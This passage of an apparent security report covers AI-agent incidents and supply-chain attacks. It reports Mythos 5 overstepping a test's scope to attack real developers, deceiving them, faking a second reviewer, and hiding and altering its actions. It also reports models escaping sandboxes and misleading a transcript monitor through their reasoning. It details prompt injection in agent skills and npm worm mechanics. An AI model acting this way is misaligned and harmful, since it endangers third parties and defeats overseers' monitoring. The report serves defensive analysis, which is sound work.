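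Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. But the revision goes against Anthropic's interest, and the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, more than 1,000 pages long, for others to check. It also agreed to an initial eight-week investigation by METR, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Repeating the scenario in a simulation

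Seven runs are too few to say how a model tends to behave, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the faulty exercise. The model could solve it only by going outside the stated scope, onto a realistic but fake internet. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

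This is a large improvement on Mythos 5 but not on the models before it. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22% in the same test, and another recent model, Sonnet 5, scored 12%. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and the newer models' results don't show steady improvement across generations. Anthropic cautions against using the test to rank models precisely.

In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it met as bots or actors.

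In this test, the models were right that they were in a simulation. A model that behaves badly after noticing this might or might not do the same in reality, and the test can't show which. The automated auditor that runs the test also tries to provoke misconduct, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. They don't measure how often a customer's agent would do such things.

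In a related test closer to ordinary work, Anthropic gave models software engineering, data and operations tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. It did not ask them to carry out a cyberattack. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These results make it harder to accept Anthropic's assurance that this behaviour is unlikely outside hacking exercises, although the tasks were impossible by design and most real ones are not.

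### How the model's reasoning misled a monitor

Anthropic also tested its safeguards by replaying the three July incidents. The misuse filters on its released models would have blocked all three, but these filters trigger almost at once on any prompt that describes a hacking exercise. So, as with OpenAI's filters, the result is little help in judging how they would perform in ordinary use.

The automatic reviewer in Claude Code is a more relevant safeguard. Like OpenAI's, it checks actions in advance. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that model's conduct looked like a normal exercise, which the reviewer is instructed not to block.

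A separate monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's claim that everything was simulated had misled it too. When the researchers gave the same monitor only the actions and their results, without the written reasoning, it flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, the monitor needed the reasoning because the actions alone didn't make the harm clear, so neither kind of evidence would have been enough for all three incidents.

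### The AISI incident

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, one large difference between Anthropic's cases and the one at AISI is that Anthropic's test machines reached the internet by mistake, whereas AISI had connected its agents on purpose.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing an existing practice network with a new one by having agents solve hacking challenges in them. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what a capable attacker could do. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

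In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, where many developers keep their code, for words related to the exercise. It found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It then put malicious code in a supposed crash fix and submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer has to approve.

Willison reproduces AISI's outline of what followed. The agent emailed both maintainers under invented names. It hid instructions in a bug report so that other people's coding agents would run harmful code. It also left a fake automated message for the next AI agent to read, saying the change had already been approved.

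The attempt failed after Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which cites Reuters. The agent denied this, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. In its reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the support would not look coordinated. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also replaced the harmful part with a new variant while claiming to have corrected an accident. The maintainer rejected the change, and it never reached the project's users.

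One attack ran briefly on somebody else's system. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a summary of AISI's technical report, describes a GitHub user who grew suspicious of a bug report and tested its code in an isolated container. The agent gained full control inside the container and looked for GitHub credentials, but found none. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

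AISI discovered the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. Nobody had been monitoring the test itself as it ran, but AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### What the AISI agent understood

AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. At one point the agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but according to iTnews, it still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. Anthropic later saw the same combination in some of its simulated runs, where Mythos 5 accepted the infrastructure as real and took the people for actors.

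Socket's *UK Cyber Test* quotes the institute's statement that it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person. The deception doesn't show whether the agent knew the maintainer was real. An agent that thought the maintainer was a scripted character might also have tried to fool that character, since doing so could have been part of the exercise. But the agent did take a real stranger for a legitimate target on very little evidence, after finding the project through a keyword search.

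AISI gave its agents an internet connection and meant them to use it, so a false prompt about internet access can't explain this case as it might explain Anthropic's. In some runs AISI supplied the wrong instructions, so the agent thought that no solution existed within the intended scope. The instructions also didn't prohibit social engineering, because AISI hadn't thought a prohibition necessary for models with safety training. A reader who commented on Schneier's post quoted another line from the prompt, instructing agents not to give up and to try different methods if their first approach failed.

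These factors made the behaviour more likely. But AISI reports that agents also did this in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so an impossible task can't be the whole cause.

The AISI incident makes Anthropic's revised account less reassuring. The account stresses that Claude acted alone and never tried to hide what it had done, but it doesn't cover this incident, in which the same model tried to hide its actions and cooperated with other agents. After people challenged it, the model edited its earlier activity on GitHub to look harmless. In another run, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind. Like OpenAI's agents, they cooperated without anyone having set up a channel for it.

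Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted its agents' network access, but not at all surprised by what happened next. AISI accepts much of this criticism. It says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to allow internet access only where someone has justified it, and to monitor tests as they run.

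An open network was not enough to produce the behaviour, however, since all seven models had the same kind of access and only two misused it. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models did not in 44 runs combined. Some of those five may have been less capable rather than more careful, since running a second identity on GitHub takes a fair amount of skill.

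## Malicious extensions offered to agent users

Mythos 5 published its malicious package during a test, with no attacker involved. Malicious extensions usually start with a person, who uploads a skill, MCP server or editor plug-in that looks useful, or tampers with a genuine one, and waits for others to install it. Such an extension can do harm in three ways:

- Its documentation persuades the user to install malware.
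- Its text instructs the agent to do something harmful with the access the agent already has.
- Its own code does the damage when it runs.

1Password, which makes a password manager, divides the danger from skills in much the same way. It warns that a company can miss all three if it checks only its agent's MCP calls, because a skill doesn't have to use MCP.

As with install scripts, a careful agent can do very little about hidden code in a tool it already uses, but it might warn a user who is about to install malware.

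### The altered Amazon Q plug-in

One version of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, is a plug-in for the editor VS Code. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that someone using the name "lkmanka58" added a malicious prompt to the plug-in's public code on 13 July 2025 to warn users about its security.

The intruder used a GitHub token that had too much access, much like the key in the PocketOS case. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held the token. The intruder used it to add code, which the build system automatically included in version 1.84.0, and that version went out to users.

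The planted text contained instructions for Amazon Q to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, and described this as cleaning, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). The attack also needed a script, which Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* says started with the plug-in and was meant to call the Amazon Q agent.

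A syntax error stopped the script from working. AWS found that the script had changed no services or customer environments. It replaced the token and released a clean version. Some people speculated that the prompt could have put a million developers at risk, but no victims are known. Nobody knows whether the agent would have followed the prompt if the script had worked.

### The postmark-mcp server

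Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. The first 15 versions were clean, but version 1.0.16 secretly sent a copy of each of the agent's emails to an outside address. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public malware database, confirms that the package turned malicious in that version.

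Koi, the security company that discovered the change, called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later, on 17 September. These dates don't support Koi's apparent claim that the tool had worked properly for months and that companies had come to depend on it.

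Koi's estimate of the damage is also shaky, as the company more or less admits. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed a fifth were in active use, and arrived at about 300 organisations losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Some of those may be repeats, and a download doesn't show that anybody sent email with the package.

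The agent's judgement was irrelevant here. The copying happened inside the tool, after the agent had handed over the email, and all the agent saw was that the email had gone out. When Koi contacted the publisher, he did not reply but deleted the package from npm. That protected new users but did nothing for existing ones, whose installed copies would have carried on copying their email. (Some package worms have since planted MCP servers of their own.)

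### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent first named ClawdBot and then Moltbot, became extremely popular in early 2026. Users run it on their own computers and connect it to their email, messages, calendars and files. A tampered release of the coding tool Cline also installed OpenClaw on some people's computers without their asking for it.

ClawHub is the marketplace where OpenClaw users find skills. The Hacker News reported that, at the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. ClawHub did not review skills before publication. According to the security company Lakera, installed skills ran without a sandbox and could run commands, read credentials and use the network with the user's full privileges.

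*ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. It was disguised as a trading bot for Polymarket, a betting site. Only a few more appeared over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw bot and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign.

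The attackers typically presented a skill as a tool for summarising YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. They included long, professional-looking documentation, which Antiy CERT thinks they probably wrote with AI. In a section headed "Prerequisites", they told users that the skill would not work until they had installed another program, which was malware.

On Macs the malware was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users got a program that recorded their keystrokes. Koi counted 111 skills posing as tools for cryptocurrency wallets and similar purposes, which suggests that the attackers mostly wanted cryptocurrency. Another 29 had names that a user might type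 by mistake instead of "clawhub".

Antiy CERT plausibly suggests that this could fool technically skilled people because they are used to installing extra components to get an AI tool working, even though they would be suspicious of a program that arrived by email.

Six of Koi's 341 skills fell outside the main campaign. Three used a similar trick with a fake login tool. The other three contained the harmful code themselves, so the attacker did not need to persuade anyone. Two of these had working market-search features but hid a backdoor that gave the attacker control of the machine. The third posed as a weather tool and stole the file where OpenClaw kept its keys. Attackers also used editor plug-ins. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw 'skill' targets crypto users on ClawHub* mentions a VS Code plug-in that posed as the assistant and delivered remote-access software before it was removed.

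### How ClawHub responded

OpenClaw's maintainers removed many of the skills by hand within days. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, added a button for reporting skills. ClawHub began hiding any skill that more than three users had reported, which helps only after several people have noticed the problem.

According to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, OpenClaw announced on 7 February that VirusTotal would scan every skill. VirusTotal is a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2026) added an analysis for skills by Google's Gemini model, which reads the whole package and summarises what it does, regardless of its description. OpenClaw says that ClawHub approves skills that pass, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw also told users that this was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can do harm through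 plain-language instructions alone.

Attackers quickly adapted to the new scanning. By 9 February, OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, had found that the scanning failed to stop 40 more malicious skills from two accounts. The group also complained that skills removed from ClawHub remained in ClawHub's public copy on GitHub, which many people download for their own use.

Later measurements show how hard it is to detect malicious skills by scanning. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, 3,214 generated in a laboratory to cover kinds of attack that are rare in practice, and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the real skills but only 21.6% of the whole set. It did well on the real skills because most of them delivered recognisable malware, but it caught only three of the 33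 that stole credentials directly. The test used VirusTotal's antivirus engines without the Gemini analysis that ClawHub also uses, so ClawHub may do better.

The scanner with the best overall score found 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 popular skills that were presumably harmless. If 2% of a marketplace's skills were malicious, a scanner with those error rates would flag about 20 malicious skills and about 230 harmless ones for every 1,000 scanned. Someone would have to review all 250, or users would learn to ignore the warnings.

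### Why the audits disagree

Koi counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 11.9%. *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, found 49 "likely malicious" skills among 2,556, or 1.9%. Other audits reported figures that differ from both.

| Audit | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share | How the auditors decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
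| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% | Nearly all used the same campaign's tactics |
| *ClawdPwned*, undated | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49 | 1.9% | Checked against OWASP's list of AI risks |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 3 February | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub | 76 | 1.9% | Confirmed by hand, with many flagged skills left unreviewed |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 on two other marketplaces | 157 | 0.16% | Ran suspicious skills and reviewed what they did |

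Timing probably explains much of the gap between Koi and *ClawdPwned*. Koi looked at ClawHub the day after the mass upload. Without the 341 skills Koi flagged, the marketplace would have held 2,516, close to the 2,556 in *ClawdPwned*. *ClawdPwned* may therefore have sampled the marketplace after the clean-up, or just before 31 January. It caught part of the campaign, since three of the five skills it names came from accounts on Antiy CERT's list of attackers. But the abstract gives no collection date, so the Timing explanation can't be confirmed.

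The standard of proof also differed. Koi could recognise hundreds of near-identical skills once it understood one. *ClawdPwned* used a broad list of AI risks. Its examples include a skill that collects full credit card details and buys things by itself, which could be a scam or just very badly designed. Its abstract also reports that 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but no whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage.

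The 1.9% in the technical report by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk matches by coincidence and shouldn't count as confirmation. The team says it did not have time to review every skill its scanner flagged, so its count of 76 is a minimum.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, used the strictest test. They ran 4,287 suspicious skills in closed containers with fake credentials as bait, reviewed by hand the 762 that did something alarming, and confirmed 157 as malicious. The marketplaces removed all 157. This method rarely labels a harmless skill malicious, but it can miss a malicious skill that behaves harmlessly during testing. The two marketplaces mostly index existing GitHub projects, so their low rate of malicious skills is weak evidence about the rate on ClawHub.

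Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious packages, far more than any total in the table. Its count covers everything that had appeared on ClawHub up to 5 February, including packages the marketplace had since deleted. Two accounts were responsible for 1,067 of the malicious packages, or 90%. In a marketplace of a few thousand skills, one attacker can change the malicious share by ten percentage points in an afternoon, so any single percentage soon goes out of date.

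Figures also become less accurate as people repeat them. On 16 February, Koi raised its count to 824, but ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills by then, so the share had fallen below 8%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's statement that the campaign planted over 800 skills, "roughly 20% of the registry", which could be true only if the registry had about 4,000 skills.

Samples can also be skewed in the other direction. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) left out 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared, and malicious skills were probably over-represented among them, according to the paper. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which covers 6,309 listings from July and August, deliberately left out the most popular skills and the unused ones.

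### Malicious and merely insecure

The most alarming percentages usually don't measure malware. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one critical security issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%, seven times as many as they confirmed to be malicious. Some of the rest may be malicious skills that they did not review, but a careless author's mistakes can also be flagged as critical.

Lakera examined 221 skills in depth and reported that 43.4% contained patterns that could let an attacker inject commands and 70.1% requested more access than they needed. It did not explain how it chose the 221. In the same audit, it linked only 44 of the 4,310 skills it had collected to ClawHavoc.

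An insecure skill harms its user only if someone exploits it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, that regularly fetches instructions from Moltbook's website. Whoever runs the site could send new instructions to the agents of as many as 1.5 million users. The danger is real, but they don't report that anyone has done this, so the attack is "argued only".

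*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) shows how misleading automatic warnings can be. Scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on a second marketplace and 6% on a third. For 2,887 flagged cases that belonged to a larger GitHub project, the team checked whether the skill's behaviour made sense in that project. A skill that manages servers, for instance, has good reason to run commands. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

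This is strong evidence that most such flags are false alarms, but it doesn't mean only 0.52% of ClawHub was malicious. The check only works on skills with a surrounding project, and attackers uploaded the ClawHavoc skills straight to ClawHub. A patient attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill, or take over someone else's project. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects that a stranger could have hijacked. This would have affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations.

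### What Unit 42 found after scanning began

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *OpenClaw's Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* in June 2026. The paper covers ClawHub from February to May, when the new scanning was in place. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that users could still download.

Two of the extensions posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting site for traders, and used the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc to install a password stealer on Macs. They appeared on 17 May, more than three months after Koi had made that trick public. Another extension dated from the early wave and was still available in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had disclosed it in March.

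The remaining two are more unusual, because they contained no malware and made money through what the agent did:

- One offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any financial question, and always to use the links in that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without touching the installed skill.
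- The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator would buy at the lowest price before giving the agents anything. Outside buyers could then mistake the agents' activity for real demand, and the operator could sell to them at a profit.

The token scheme is recognisably fraud. The financial adviser is closer to hidden advertising, but it still misleads users who ask an agent for neutral advice and get a paid recommendation. Neither looks much like an ordinary virus, so it is unsurprising that malware scanners missed them.

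OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts, and it has since brought in NVIDIA to help check new skills. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so we can't calculate a failure rate for the scanning. It also doesn't give the number of victims or estimate how much money they lost.

### How often the agent's decisions mattered

| Case | How it was meant to do harm | Could a more careful agent have prevented it? |
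|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q plug-in | Code started the agent and gave it a written order | Yes, by refusing the order |
| postmark-mcp | Its own code copied emails | No, because the agent could not see the copying |
| 338 of Koi's 341 skills | A false prerequisite | Sometimes, by refusing to install it or warning the user |
| Koi's other three skills | Their own code | Only by inspecting the code before running it |
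| Three of Unit 42's five skills | Malware that the user or agent had to install | Sometimes |
| Unit 42's two financial schemes | Instructions to the agent | Yes |

The largest group is also the least clear, because reports differ on whether the false prerequisites were meant for the user or the agent. Koi and Antiy CERT mostly describe a human who reads the instructions and pastes a command into a terminal. Unit 42 and Guo and colleagues also describe agents that install the program themselves. Either could have happened, since OpenClaw reads the same document as its user and can run commands. But none of these reports includes a record from a victim's machine showing whether the user or the agent followed the instructions.

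This ambiguity helps explain a large disagreement in the research. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk found prompt injection in 91% of their confirmed malicious skills, while Guo and colleagues found that only 12 of 703 (1.7%) targeted the agent's own goals, identity or instructions. The Snyk team counted any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, which would cover many false prerequisites. Guo and colleagues classed those as malware delivery.

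The 12 skills are few but worth watching. One changed the agent's settings to run the attacker's code at the start of every later session. Another rewrote the agent's purpose to serve the skill's author and instructed it to spread the author's project to other agents. That instruction is an attempt at onward spread, the fifth link of a full chained attack. Guo and colleagues describe the instruction but do not report any agent carrying it out.

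Laboratory results show that a malicious skill can work through written instructions alone. Guo and colleagues loaded the skills they had generated into a real coding agent in a sandbox, and 75.8% of those that relied only on instructions passed the test. But a skill also passed if the agent noticed the attack and refused, so the agent may have obeyed less often than that.

The agent's decision was clearly essential in only a few documented cases: the failed attack on Amazon Q, the two financial schemes and most of the 12 skills. It might have mattered in hundreds of others. Training agents to distrust demands for extra software could prevent some infections, but a user who badly wants a skill to work can still paste the installation command by hand.

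### How much harm is confirmed

Attackers published these extensions, and most of the extensions could do what they were built for. Much less is known about what happened to users. AWS found no damage from the Amazon Q plug-in. The postmark-mcp code copied emails, but neither Koi nor Postmark names an affected organisation or says how many emails the publisher received.

Downloads are the closest available measure of the number of victims on ClawHub. Lakera recorded at least 12,559 downloads of the 44 campaign skills it identified. Antiy CERT found 14,285 downloads of 60 skills from one account that were still available when it published its findings. The figures may overlap, so adding them could count some downloads twice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that publishers can inflate download numbers to make a skill look popular.

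Even a genuine download usually didn't infect anyone unless the user or agent also installed the fake prerequisite. None of these reports includes a count of those installations, which could number in the thousands or far fewer. People whose cryptocurrency was stolen might never have connected the theft with a skill they had recently tried.

Unit 42 found that attackers were still using a server behind the first wave for new malicious skills more than three months after Koi had exposed it. This is indirect evidence that the campaign was profitable, since criminals don't usually maintain a server that makes them no money. However, they may also have been using it to make money from people who had never used OpenClaw.

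## Poisoned packages that spread through build pipelines

A malicious skill on ClawHub reached only the people who installed it. A package worm spreads further because it uses its victims' publishing rights to tamper with software that other people already trust. Such worms have spread through npm since September 2025. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026), written in October 2026, says they had gone from novel to ordinary within the year.

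### The propagation loop

A poisoned package usually starts to spread when installing it exposes a token, as GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes. Microsoft traced the next steps in ChainDrop, a worm from August 2026. Once ChainDrop has a publishing token, it lists the packages that the token's owner can release, adds a copy of itself to each and publishes them as small updates.

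Many projects accept small updates automatically, so the altered versions soon reach people who never chose to install them. Some of their machines also hold publishing tokens, which the malware uses to publish more altered packages. On a machine without a usable credential, the malware can still steal data but cannot publish more copies.

According to GitHub, attackers want stolen credentials both to spread the malware and to carry out later break-ins, so the damage can continue long after npm has removed the last poisoned package.

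### Nx, August 2025

The attack on Nx had every part of the loop except the last. Nx is a tool for building large software projects and is installed about six million times a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the maintainers' account of the attack, which happened on 26 August 2025.

The attackers found an injection flaw in an automated check that read the title of every proposed change to Nx's code. Anyone could propose a change, and commands in its title could run with the project's own permissions. The attackers used this flaw to start Nx's publishing process with their own script, which sent them the publishing token. They then released malicious versions of Nx, which stayed on npm for four hours.

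Those versions lacked provenance, a signed record of which pipeline built a package. The maintainers could tell from this that the releases had not come from their pipeline, but npm still let people install them.

The malware collected tokens and keys and published them in new public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed this way. GitHub took the repositories down, but more than 24 hours later almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked.

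On 28 August, attackers began using the leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, while GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked secrets, counted 10,767. Removing a leaked token from public view did little good while the token remained valid.

The Nx malware stole npm tokens but didn't use them to infect other packages, so Krebs on Security (2025) does not class it as a worm. When Wiz published its analysis, almost 100 of the stolen npm tokens still worked.

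### Shai-Hulud and its November successor

The first worm appeared less than three weeks after the Nx attack. Researchers called it Shai-Hulud because it gave that name to the repositories where it published stolen secrets. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Krebs on Security that the first altered package dated from about 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025. Daniel dos Santos Pereira, an engineer at Loka, flagged the attack the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attack*.

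Shai-Hulud used each npm token it found to infect up to 20 of the most popular packages the token gave access to. Its victims included the security company CrowdStrike, which removed the affected packages and said its main product did not use them.

Krebs on Security reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September. SecurityWeek gave a similar count and reported more than 700 malicious versions from over 40 developer accounts. A week later, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, put the total at over 500 packages in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). GitHub, which owns the npm registry, also says in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the malware.

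Eriksen said of the worm, "Once the first person got compromised, there was no stopping it." When he spoke, about six hours had passed without a newly infected package, but he warned that the worm could lie dormant and start again if one more person installed it by accident.

Attackers uploaded packages carrying a second version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, over three days from Friday 21 November. CyberScoop credits Eriksen with finding them late that Sunday. Early reports mentioned almost 500 packages and more than 26,000 exposed GitHub repositories. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) later counted 796 packages.

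In September, Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, had proposed requiring a person to approve every release with a second factor that phishing can't capture. The Nx team had already adopted something close to this after it was attacked. GitHub's staged publishing follows the same idea.

### SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026

Socket found the next malware in this family in February 2026. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) lists 19 malicious packages and four harmless ones that the attackers may have been saving for later. Many had names that developers might mistake for those of popular packages. Several imitated Claude Code, and one imitated OpenClaw.

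Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the malicious packages worked like the ones they imitated, so developers had little reason to suspect them. On a developer's computer, the malware stole cryptocurrency keys within seconds, then waited 48 to 96 hours before searching password managers and trying to spread. Such a delay makes it harder to connect the theft with the installation. The malware skipped the delay in build pipelines, where nobody is watching and a publishing credential may be available.

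SANDWORM_MODE's code shows that it could publish infected packages with a victim's npm credentials or add a malicious dependency to the victim's GitHub projects. However, all 19 packages on the published list came from two accounts that the attackers controlled, and none belonged to a victim. The evidence that it spread onward is therefore much weaker than the evidence for Shai-Hulud.

Socket thinks the worm's creators were probably still testing and developing it, according to SC Media. Socket told npm, GitHub and the network company Cloudflare about the worm before publishing its findings. All three removed the parts they hosted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*.

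### Mini Shai-Hulud, April and May 2026

Unit 42 dates the first Mini Shai-Hulud campaign to 29 April 2026 and attributes two more waves in May to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

On 11 May the worm hit TanStack, a widely used set of libraries for building web applications. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) is a first-hand report from StepSecurity, the security company whose AI tool for analysing packages detected the attack. The same wave affected the French AI company Mistral. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counted over 170 affected packages on npm and two on PyPI, with 404 malicious versions in total.

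The TanStack case doesn't quite fit the usual loop. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the project's statement that the attackers had stolen no npm tokens. They instead took the credential they needed from the memory of a machine running a pipeline. Trusted publishing removes the long-lived token, but a pipeline still needs a short-lived credential to publish, and hostile code that can reach that credential can use it before it expires.

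The wave of 19 May was simpler and faster, and came from one npm account, "atool", which maintained 547 packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* found 637 malicious versions of 314 of those packages, published in two automated bursts. The first released about 317 versions in 17 minutes.

The worm's source code became public in mid-May. Copycats have made it harder to tell which later attacks are TeamPCP's work, according to Unit 42.

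### Miasma, June 2026

On 1 June an attacker bypassed code review at Red Hat, a large maker of business software, and released a worm called Miasma in at least 32 of its packages. Two days later a new variant of the worm appeared in 57 others. Semgrep's *Miasma v2* (2026) reports more than 286 malicious versions and explains that the new variant ran through a small file that tells npm how to build part of a package for a particular machine. Earlier worms in the family usually ran through install scripts, which scanners already checked for.

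GitHub (2026) announced on 9 June that version 12 of the npm installer would block that route by default too.

Miasma also forged provenance, so the missing signature that had exposed the Nx attack was no longer a reliable warning sign.

The worm also had a route through GitHub that didn't involve npm. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a change to five related projects that was labelled a dependency update but updated no dependencies. Instead, it added the malware, along with settings to start it automatically when a developer opened the project in any of five programs, including Claude Code.

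Dataminr, a company that tracks security threats, attributes the disabling of 73 Microsoft repositories on GitHub to Miasma. It also reports that on 9 June somebody published what they claimed was the complete Miasma toolkit. In another wave on 24 June, the attackers took over one maintainer's account and updated more than 20 package versions in under three seconds, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026), which cites Microsoft.

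### ChainDrop, August 2026

ChainDrop began on 4 August with keyv, a small data-storage library that many other packages use. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* reports that attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account and added malicious files directly to the project's code.

The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* that the poisoned version of keyv went out through trusted publishing and had valid provenance. Both protections worked as designed, because the release had come from keyv's own pipeline, but neither checks whether the code in that pipeline is what the maintainer intended. A person who had to approve each release might have noticed the problem, although someone who approves dozens of routine updates could also have approved this one without checking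 it.

The worm spread from keyv to packages that depended on it. OpenNET counts 444 packages and 2,212 malicious releases in total. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*, another first-hand report from the same day, describes how ChainDrop used stolen npm credentials to infect the other packages its victims could publish.

ChainDrop relied on install scripts, which npm 12 had stopped running by default a month earlier, so it presumably spread mostly through machines that hadn't upgraded. The attackers prepared for takedowns by having infected machines look up the address of their control server in the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company can edit. Late on 4 August, Unit 42 saw the attackers move their whole control network with a single Ethereum transaction, without updating the malware.

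### September and October 2026

In *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, Woollacott (2026) reports that in September Aikido found that a Shai-Hulud worm payload had reappeared in four new npm releases after a gap of 111 days. The payload passed npm's malware scanning even though researchers had already documented it.

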